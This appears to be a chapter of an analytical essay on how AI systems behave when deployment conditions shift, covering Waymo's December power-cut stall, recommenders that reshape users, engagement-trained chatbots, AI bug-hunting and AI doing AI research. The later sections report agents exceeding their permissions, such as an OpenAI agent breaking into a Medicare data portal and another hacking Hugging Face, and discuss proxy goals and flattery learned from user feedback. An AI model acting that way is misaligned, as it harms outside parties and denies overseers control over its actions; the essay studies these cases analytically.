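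Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing the following March. Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer. Other accounts say that more than 1,500 separate cars stopped, though one car could have stopped more than once. People had to retrieve more than 60 cars by hand.

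The backlog also affected Waymo's phone line for emergency services, where a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation agency, lists at least three cars that got in the way of emergency crews. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on two calls, one of them to the substation fire.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several others. The power cut had also affected mobile networks, so the cars might have lost contact with the operators. Or the operators might have given advice that the cars would not accept. Smith also suggested that the industry has poor systems for sorting requests when there are too many. This explanation fits best with what Waymo later said. Some taxis were blocking others, so operators needed to free them in the right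 order, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

The cars had met dark traffic lights before, and the correct response was the same as always, but this time many more cars met them at once. An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 taxis, each taxi needs help once every ten hours, and an operator takes one minute to answer. That is 100 requests an hour, which would keep fewer than two operators busy. If the requests are independent, a company with ten operators will almost never keep a car waiting.

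Then the power fails, and each car needs help after every ten minutes of driving, though it drives no worse than before. At first, 100 cars a minute need help, and the ten operators can help only ten of them. The queue grows until about 900 of the 1,000 cars are stopped, each waiting about an hour and a half for one minute of help. The company would need around 100 operators to keep up, more than 50 times the number it keeps busy on a normal day.

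*Safety Cases* anticipates this kind of trouble when it discusses staged deployment, distinguishing failures that happen independently from failures that happen together. A car with a separate brake on each wheel can survive a snapped cable because the others are unlikely to snap at the same moment. Widening an AI's use in stages gives people a chance to see independent failures becoming more common. Failures with a common cause may give no such warning. Waymo had expanded in many stages, and its remote help system had coped throughout, including during smaller power cuts. But each small expansion added cars that would need help from the same operators at the same time in a large power cut.

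The confirmation rule also resembles a proxy goal, although people wrote it rather than an AI learning it. A car that waits whenever it is unsure makes the streets safer on a normal day, but a thousand cars doing so during an emergency make them more dangerous, a problem that a small pilot would never have shown.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main fix was a way to tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that a car at a dark traffic light can proceed without contacting anyone. This is sensible because one message can serve 1,000 cars facing the same problem. But a wrong message would also reach every car at once, and nobody would be checking each junction.

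Waymo also told the hearing that it had revised its emergency procedures, given its hotline staff more training and improved staffing for major incidents. But it would not say how many people it had added, and it did not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices into its software. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect emergency workers with a human operator within 30 seconds.

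A power cut is only one way for a whole city to change at once, and Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm in November 2026 and held up traffic, and that the company suspended service in the city. Less than a week later, with another storm in the forecast, Waymo withdrew its Bay Area taxis before the rain arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. That was probably the right decision, and it suggests that the company had learned something, but the same precaution would not work for an earthquake, which nobody can forecast.

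### Where there is a safe stop

Stopping did some good in December. Officials complained afterwards about blocked roads and unanswered calls, not about taxis speeding through dark junctions. The mistake was also much better than one that leaves no time to respond, because Waymo could suspend the service, send the cars back to their depots in groups and change the software before the next power cut.

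But many of the cars had not really stopped safely. The engineering standard for self-driving vehicles calls the state a car should reach when it can't continue a "minimal risk condition". Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as one. A car parked at the kerb has reached such a condition, while one that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably hasn't. On this view, a car that needs remote help to leave the lane shouldn't be called fully self-driving, even inside its own domain.

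Other transformative tasks differ widely in how safely the AI can stop. An AI searching for a proof can stop at any moment without harming anyone. An AI doing cancer research can usually pause between experiments, although patients already in a trial would still need care. An AI balancing a power grid can't pause, because supply has to match demand from second to second, and an AI defending a hospital's computers can't pause during an attack without helping the attacker. For these tasks, somebody has to keep a second system ready to take over, and it has to work in the same emergency in which the first one failed.

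For some tasks, stopping is also no longer safe once people come to rely on the AI. San Francisco could do without Waymo for a night because most people still had other ways to get around. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that consider mass dependence on automated vehicles. If a city that no longer had human drivers needed to evacuate, parking every taxi at the kerb would strand people.

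## Recommendation systems that change their own users

Once a city has adapted to driverless taxis by giving up its human drivers, the taxis have to serve a city that depends on them. Recommendation systems also change the people they serve, but much faster. They choose which videos, posts or articles people see, record the responses, and use them to decide what to show next. What people see affects what they later want, so each version of the system helps produce the data used to train the next.

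Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, called this kind of change auto-induced distributional shift. A crash-prediction system trained in summer faces an ordinary distribution shift when the roads turn snowy, because the system did not cause the snow. A system that warns drivers of collisions causes a shift itself, because drivers who heed the warnings crash less often, as intended. The shift becomes a problem with a system such as a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks, which can raise its score either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict.

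A recommendation system could change its own users in two ways, which match the two basic kinds of distribution shift. If it shows inflammatory articles, moderate readers may leave, which changes p(*x*), the mix of people it serves. If it keeps showing the same false story, the readers who stay may start to believe it and click on similar stories, which changes p(*y*|*x*), how a given reader responds.

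### Causing a shift and being rewarded for it

Almost any recommender changes its users somewhat, just as any newspaper does, but that is different from being rewarded in training for changing them. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise the AI's score, and "revealed" if the training method can teach the AI that behaviour. With ordinary training on clicks, a recommender may still change people by accident, but the incentive to do so usually stays hidden, because each update reduces the error on today's predictions without accounting for their effect on next week's readers.

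The researchers built two very small tests to find out whether a different training method could reveal the incentive while the score stayed the same. In one test, a model repeatedly guesses two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Guessing too high therefore worsens the model's current score but makes its future task easier.

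In the other test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its reward by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a full point in the next. The agent's objective is to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating counts as failure because it means the agent is giving up current reward to improve its own future inputs.

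Plain training passed both tests almost every time, but population-based training often failed. This method trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happens to improve its own future inputs soon scores well, so it gets copied. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement. The researchers got similar failures when they replaced this selection step with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, and had it maximize total reward over several steps.

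Without any outer selection step, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed the prisoner's dilemma test in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates after having cooperated, so it credits its current move with a reward that its previous move earned. The researchers had to choose the agent's starting conditions carefully to produce these failures, and under ordinary conditions it always learned to defect.

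They then built a toy news service with ten kinds of reader and ten kinds of article, and trained the system only to predict clicks. Whenever the system put an article at the top of the page, the kind of reader who saw it became slightly more interested in its topic. The more the topic already appealed to those readers, the more likely they were to come back. After a few hundred steps, a single kind of reader typically made up nearly the whole audience. With population-based training, the system became accurate sooner, and its readers' interests also changed sooner and further. The extra change appeared only in models that were more than about 60% accurate. Less accurate models changed their readers less than models with plain training did, which suggests that this incentive matters more as systems improve.

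As a remedy, the researchers tried moving each model to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another model would benefit from any investment it made. This "context swapping" reduced failures in the small tests to nearly the level of plain training, though with ten learners and constant replacement, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not noticeably reduce the drift in the news service. The copies of the audience had diverged, so each move gave the model readers who needed different recommendations.

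The researchers built the shift into the news service, so the experiment can't show how much real readers change. It does show that the choice of training method can turn an accidental side effect into something the system exploits. This matters outside the laboratory because companies also select among recommenders. An engineering team that tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the most engagement after a month is doing roughly what population-based training does, even if each version learned only to predict the next click.

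### When retraining settles down

A company that notices its users changing can retrain the model on fresh data, but the new model changes the users again, so the company retrains again. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues worked out a condition under which this cycle ends. Their paper began the study of "performative prediction", meaning prediction that affects what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work that followed.

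Let *θ* stand for all of a model's adjustable values. The distribution map *D* gives the data, *D*(*θ*), that people produce once the model is in use. The loss *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the model's penalty on a piece of data *z*. Retraining means finding the model, *G*(*θ*), with the lowest average loss on *D*(*θ*). A model is stable if retraining gives the same model back, so that *G*(*θ*) = *θ*.

Three numbers decide whether retraining is sure to get there. (Two of the letters had other meanings in the theorem about mice and cheese.)

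- *ε* is the sensitivity of the map. If two models are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce are at most *εd* apart, where the distance between two sets of data is the least average distance you would have to move the points of one to turn it into the other.
- *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes.
- *γ* is the least amount by which the loss curves upward as the model's values change. If *γ* is small, the loss has a nearly flat bottom, and a slight push can move its lowest point a long way.

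Now take two models a distance *d* apart. Their data differ by at most *εd*, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most *βεd*, and the lowest points of those losses are at most *βεd*/*γ* apart. One round of retraining therefore gives

‖*G*(*θ*) − *G*(*θ*′)‖ ≤ (*εβ*/*γ*) × ‖*θ* − *θ*′‖.

If *εβ*/*γ* is less than 1, each round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point. If it is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance to that point by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. If it is 1.2, retraining might still settle, but this is no longer guaranteed.

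A simple linear case shows both outcomes. Suppose a video service uses one number, *θ*, as its estimate of how many hours a day people want to watch, and fills their feeds to match. People then watch 2 + *k*(*θ* − 2) hours on average, and the service takes that average as its next estimate. With half the squared error as the loss, *β* and *γ* are both 1 and *ε* is *k*, so the factor is *k*. The stable point is two hours. If *k* is 0.5 and the service starts an hour too high, its estimate is off by less than four seconds after ten rounds. If *k* is 1.2 and it starts six minutes too high, the gap grows to about 37 minutes after ten rounds and continues to grow.

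The estimate of two hours of television is stable because it matches what people watch when the service acts on it, but that doesn't make two hours a good amount. They might all have been happier with one. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to customers who seem likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely, so retraining could settle on a model that predicts these defaults accurately partly because the bank's own rates cause them.

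The survey distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data that results from deploying it. A stable model isn't necessarily optimal, or vice versa, although under some conditions the two are close. An optimal model is usually much harder to find, because the company has to learn how people would respond to models it has never deployed. "Optimal" also refers only to the company's loss. If that loss measures errors in predicting clicks, the model with the lowest loss might be one that leads all readers to click on the same thing.

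The theorem also describes real recommenders less well than its simple condition suggests. Large neural networks don't have losses that curve upward everywhere, so for them there is no positive *γ*. The basic theory assumes that people respond to each model as if it were their first, so withdrawing a model undoes its effects. Later work drops this assumption, and field experiments suggest that this is right.

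### What happens to real users

In the spring of 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users tried to get people to go to bed by asking 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted these videos in the feeds of a random tenth of its users until each had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. The first group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks later, their night use was still 3.6% higher.

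Only about 18% of the group received a reminder, and the boost changed at most one video in a typical day's feed of 400. Luo and colleagues think the lasting effect came mainly from the recommender. It had underestimated how much some people liked celebrities and similar entertainment, so it seldom showed them such videos and got little data that could correct the mistake until the reminders supplied it. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos in these users' feeds was about 4% higher than in other people's, while the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower.

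In terms of performative prediction, the old feed may have been a stable point that was poor even by the platform's own standard, and one week's campaign was enough to move the feed away from it. The researchers think the recommender discovered tastes that people already had, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed. Some users may also have got into the habit of staying up late, which would have lasted whatever the feed showed them.

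Evidence on political opinions is mixed. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of YouTube's interface. In three of them, participants chose videos about gun control or the minimum wage from recommendations that were either balanced or slanted three to one towards the side they had just watched. In the fourth, the researchers gave some people increasingly extreme videos. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable effect on their opinions. This is good evidence against rapid mass radicalization, but sessions lasted half an hour at most, so we can infer little about the effects of years of use. The researchers also can't rule out effects on a small, vulnerable group.

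A longer experiment on a real platform did find an effect, but only when people switched from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to spend about seven weeks in 2023 on one of the two feeds. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on questions about policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party loyalty and their hostility to the other party did not change.

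Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on political attitudes, although about three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment. This is probably because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. This also helps explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effect, since it only tested removing the algorithm. People who had chosen a chronological feed may be unusual, and other platforms may have different effects. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who relies on being able to stop such a system, because X's users could easily turn the algorithm off, but doing so didn't reverse its effect on their opinions.

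These experiments measured how users changed. None tested whether a recommender changes people *because* that improves its score, which is the incentive Krueger and colleagues were asking about. To test for that incentive in the field, researchers would have to train two recommenders towards the same score, only one of them by a method that can take account of how its users change, and compare their users over months.

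### Chatbots that learn from their users

Companies now train language models on users' reactions too. Such a chatbot can influence people in more ways than a feed can, because it writes the content itself and can respond to what each person says.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried this at Meta, using the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's message. They chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they trained a separate model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one. Across ten earlier chatbots, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

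They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but with no reward, a small reward or a larger reward for predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the small reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, partly because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it should. With too much weight on hearts, the model began to end messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to close a conversation.

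In this case, a proxy goal diverged from the intended one in a real product. The version predicted to get more hearts did get more, but hearts were only a proxy for user satisfaction. Among chatbots not trained to collect hearts, one that got more of them was probably more pleasant to use. Once training rewarded hearts directly, it could teach a model to add an affectionate sign-off, which might attract hearts without making the model more useful. The test didn't measure whether the users themselves changed, for example by coming to expect affection from software.

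A later Meta project repeated the loop many times. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of them to the public, and each new round of training drew on recent conversations with users. In seven-day comparisons, seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The team found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, so it relied mostly on trained annotators. But it asked them which replies were more engaging, so their careful supervision still steered the model towards engagement.

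This is also staged deployment, but a seven-day comparison shows only whether this month's model holds people's attention better than last month's. Everyone in both groups may have spent the past year talking to earlier versions, so the comparison can't measure what that year did to them. Luo and colleagues recommend judging changes to recommenders over much longer periods, after finding that the effects of a one-week campaign lasted two months beyond its end.

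Richer measurements might also help. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction, so that developers can see which behaviour a model is exploiting and penalize it. The paper cites evidence that training for immediate satisfaction damages people's long-term trust and can make them dependent. With these measurements, developers could at least look for such effects, provided someone had already decided to count dependence as a harm rather than as customer loyalty.

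### When the judges change too

Checking each small step works if the checkers keep roughly the same standards. Engineers can compare a taxi's crashes this year with last year's because what counts as a crash hasn't changed. But users judge a chatbot or a feed by what they like, which depends partly on what it has been giving them.

Suppose users object to a new model only if it flatters them at least 2% more than they are used to. The company releases an update every week, each 1% more flattering than the last. Nobody objects, because people get used to each version before the next arrives. After 70 weeks the flattery has doubled, and users approve of a model they would have rejected at the start. This happens even though people supervise every update and none of the updates is an extreme distribution shift.

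This weakens the optimists' reply to the general argument. Slow, supervised change can still move the world a long way from an AI's training if the supervisors' own judgments change too. The optimists are right that people can introduce an AI gradually, and recommenders show that a system can reach billions of people without any sudden leap. But a system that aims to predict people well and one that aims to make them predictable will behave the same on a fixed set of old records, because the people in the records can't respond. The difference appears only once the system is in use. The early steps may also give little warning, since the sign of trouble would be unhappy users, and the system may be changing what users are happy with.

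To keep a fixed point of comparison, the company could ask people who had never used the product to judge the seventieth version against the first, or leave a random group of users on an old version for a year. Either test would reveal the flattery, but it wouldn't settle what to do about every change, because people also change their minds for good reasons. Comparing users with their former selves would also flag someone who learned to love opera from a recommender, and Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Somebody has to decide which changes users would endorse, and they can't rely only on the users' present approval.

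Much of this is avoidable, which counts against the strong claim. A platform can offer a chronological feed, and a proof-writing AI has no audience to win over. An AI that teaches, advises or keeps people company for years can't avoid influencing them, but its developers can avoid rewarding it for doing so. The weak claim has more support here, because the Chinese platform earns money from advertising, virtual gifts and sales, all of which grow with the time people spend on it. Such a company has little reason to pay for a year-long comparison that might show it should make its product less engaging. And if many AI systems across an economy each shifted people's habits slightly, any one company's comparison would miss most of the combined effect.

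The users in these cases adapted without noticing, unlike attackers, who study a system to get past it.

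## Finding and repairing software flaws

Attackers deliberately adapt to defenses. When a company repairs a flaw in its software, they look for another, and some study the repair to learn how to break into machines whose owners haven't installed it. By late 2026, AI was doing much of the searching for both attackers and defenders. Of the jobs AI already does at large scale, this one is most like the chip-burner's, because skilled people are always working against the AI.

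### From flaw to repair

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner never intended. For example, a program might reserve memory for a name of 100 characters but never check the name's length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, and a carefully chosen one might give its sender control of the machine. An AI agent looking for such flaws reads the code, guesses where a check is missing, writes an input that should trigger the flaw, and tries it on an isolated copy of the program. If the copy crashes, the guess was probably right.

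Like Lean's check of a proof, the crash doesn't depend on the agent's motives, so it provides some of the same assurance. But it doesn't show whether an attacker could use the mistake, and no test can fully confirm that a repair leaves the rest of the program working. So the program's maintainers usually review each report, approve a change and release it, and users then have to install it. Flaws that become public get an entry, called a CVE, in a worldwide catalogue named Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.

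In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 by early June. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and publishes a ledger of what it finds there.

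### A record year

By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI. Anthropic accounts for about 0.5% of the year's total, so the increase is the work of many people using many tools.

Microsoft used to fix about 100 flaws a month. In October it fixed more than 1,400, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*).

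Microsoft can pay people to repair its own products, but volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that on 2 November Anthropic's ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. The numbers come from VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the eight weeks before 2 November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws to its total but only 15 fixes, and the number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw.

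Some of this criticism goes too far. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) concluded that part of it rests on a misreading of Anthropic's own figures. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) that Anthropic had confirmed 629 repairs by the end of November. Maintainers would need nearly 50 years to clear the backlog at the rate the ledger recorded in September and October, but about ten months at the rate implied by the later figure. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the real rate is hard to know, but reports were clearly arriving faster than maintainers could deal with them.

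VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real. That percentage covers only the 6,376 of 37,966 candidates that outside reviewers had checked, according to *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026). In October, Anthropic launched a service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports they received and accepted only six, all of low severity. The contrast suggests that the reviewers had been filtering out many poor reports, although curl is only one project and its maintainers may be unusually strict.

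### Whether the attacks were new

Attackers changed their methods much less than these totals might suggest. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents, but found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC saw.

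VulnCheck also found that attackers were still exploiting only about 1.4% of published flaws. But if that share stays the same while the number of flaws doubles, the number that attackers exploit will double too, from about 670 to about 1,400. The US government added 37% more flaws to its list of those with confirmed attacks than it had a year earlier, while the number of published flaws rose 105% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Researchers at Cisco Talos, the security group that made this comparison, expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has checked the world's old code.

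People had also predicted much of this. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI-assisted searching for flaws would be the most significant change in the period to 2027. The agency's chief technology officer later told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", as The Record reported. So although the volume was new, developers could have included something like it in an AI's training.

The best evidence against continuity came on 1 December. Britain's AI Security Institute had spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without deliberately planting a way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the institute tested three models on it with their usual cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and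 the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier tests.

The simulated company had no security team to notice an intruder, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. Even so, two models could still use their skills in a network that nobody had attacked before. This supports the pessimists' claim that skills carry over to unfamiliar settings, but the models were told to attack, so the test provides no evidence about their values.

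Whether conditions became unfamiliar in 2026 therefore depends partly on who faced them. A volunteer who used to get one report a month and now gets one a day has a very different job, while an AI that has searched 10,000 programs does much the same thing when it searches the next one. Waymo's taxis had a similar problem in the San Francisco power cut. Dark traffic lights were familiar to them, but they met so many that the people helping them fell behind.

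### How the goals could come apart

Even if each program looks familiar, a backlog of unrepaired flaws could reveal whether an AI wants safer software or only wants to find as many flaws as possible. Suppose developers reward an AI for every real flaw it reports, hoping that it will make software safer. While maintainers have time to repair everything it reports, the proxy goal of finding flaws works as well as the intended one. Once they fall behind, another hundred minor reports may keep them from noticing a serious one. An AI that wanted safer software would then report less, or write repairs that maintainers could easily check.

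This is a separating shift caused by something outside the code the AI reads. It is fairly easy to manage because people decide how many reports to send, can see the backlog growing, and could reward the AI for completed repairs. Someone would still have to check that the AI didn't start choosing trivial flaws because those are the quickest to repair.

Opponents can cause a worse kind of shift than accidental changes in the world, because they have a reason to search for situations that expose a proxy goal. Someone who wanted the mouse in the earlier maze example to fail would never put the cheese in its usual corner. Similarly, an attacker who learned that a defensive AI trusted some kind of file could hide harmful code in that kind of file every time.

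Defenders can search for these situations before attackers do. The adversarial training method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried on maze agents automates this search, and security firms have long paid people to attack their clients' systems for the same reason. But a defender has to find many such situations, while an attacker may need only one and can keep looking after training ends.

### Agents that entered other people's systems

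On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Documents released in parliament, including an email from OpenAI, describe the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then retrieved public and non-public files from the Medicare portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

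Looking up spending figures is routine office work, and every day people run into data they aren't allowed to see. An obstacle that made getting the data conflict with respecting other people's systems was enough for the AI to go wrong, even though neither the world nor scientific theory had changed.

Gillen and Barnett argued that an AI useful enough for hard research must be able to find a new approach when the first is blocked. The Medicare agent did this on an easy task. Nobody has shown whether it had learned the goal of finishing tasks by any means, or had some idea of permission that didn't cover this case. Either way, the incident weakens both the optimists' hope that familiar work is safe and the pessimists' argument that the danger comes mainly from radical novelty.

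The other incidents are less clear. In the best known, an OpenAI agent acting on its own initiative hacked a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks that gave agents no safe way to stop and the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations. Both depend on how people set up the work. An agent that can report "I couldn't do this" without losing reward has less reason to look for a forbidden way to succeed.

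*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, like OpenAI's models, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means. Evaluators may ask a model to break into something during a security test, so what matters is whether it stays within the test. A model that searches thoroughly for a way into a practice target may also find a way out of the test environment.

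People were slow to notice some of these failures. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and the email sat in an inbox for public tips for another day and a half. In October, OpenAI disclosed two more incidents that it rated critical and had discovered only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

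With so many runs, even very rare failures add up. An agent that misbehaved once in 100 million runs would misbehave about ten times in a billion. Testing it on 10,000 tasks would almost certainly miss this, so developers have to monitor agents in use closely enough to stop them in time.

### Who sets the pace

Attackers won't wait while defenders test their tools. David Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argues that defenders also can't use AI as freely as attackers can, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. A single failure also matters much more to a defender. An attacker's agent can fail on 99 machines and still succeed by getting into the next one, but a hospital is in trouble if its AI repairs 99 machines and breaks the one that holds the patient records.

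This puts pressure on defenders to remove people from decisions. The NCSC now wants organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours, and Futurescot describes the agency's vision of AI agents that find weaknesses and contain breaches at machine speed. Yet the agency and its partners abroad also warn that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The weak claim looks right for stopping an attack in progress, because a defender who needs an hour to approve every action will often lose to an attacker who doesn't.

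Only some decisions have to be made at an attacker's speed. An AI might have to disconnect an infected computer within seconds, but people can reconnect it later if the AI was wrong. A repair can usually wait a few hours while somebody tests it. An AI searching old code has to find a flaw before an attacker does, even if the flaw has been there for ten years, but it doesn't need permission to change anything. Defenders can therefore use their fastest and least supervised AI only for actions that are easy to undo.

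They can also make themselves harder to attack without using AI. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC's first advice was to disconnect anything that doesn't need to be online. This works against attackers of any speed and doesn't depend on any AI's learned goals.

Developers had some control over who could use the strongest models. Anthropic began with its 50 partners and had moved to three levels of access by October, as Todd (2026) describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. This staged deployment gave defenders only a short head start. Models that anyone can download are about four to six months behind the best, and the NCSC expects them to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. Some attackers already use the stronger models through illegal resellers.

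The Medicare breach had little to do with this pressure. OpenAI ran a research agent without its usual safeguards and left the agent's actions unexamined for weeks, and no attacker forced it to do either. The agent could have worked from a stored copy of the internet, as OpenAI's agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem a few months later. Its spending figures might have been slightly out of date, but it could not have broken into a live portal.

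Isolation doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models reached real systems from inside tests, and an AI that defends a live network has to be connected to it. Still, the people running these agents decided what the agents could reach, who watched them and whether anyone had to approve unusual steps. If they gave up some of that control to save time, they were probably thinking of competition from other AI companies.

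## AI systems that do AI research

AI companies compete mainly by building better models, and AI now does a growing share of that work. Most of it is ordinary. An agent writes code to test an idea, trains a small model, finds out why the training crashed and plots the results. The laboratory will look much the same next month, so an AI doing this research may never have to act in a world unlike the one it was trained on. But the research changes the AI itself, by producing a new model with new abilities, and perhaps new goals, which then helps to build the next one.

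An AI that learns for years on a cancer project changes gradually, and people may not notice when its behaviour shifts. In AI research, by contrast, a company can stop and test each new model before using it. Optimists hope that each model will differ only slightly from the one before, so that people can catch problems while they are small. Catching them early depends on how much changes between tests and on whether people can tell good research from research that only looks good.

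### How much of the work AI does

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better task selection may explain part of the rise (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

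Time spent checking an agent's work reduces the time it saves. If checking took no time, a 46% completion rate would nearly double a researcher's speed on such tasks. Suppose instead that a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person starts from scratch whenever the agent has failed. At March's rate, the average task takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours, a saving of 6%. At October's rate, it takes 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.12 hours, a saving of 29%. Even at October's rate, delegating would save no time if the check took more than about 83 minutes. This calculation leaves out failed attempts that a person could fix with a little help, but it shows why companies prefer to give agents work that is quick to check.

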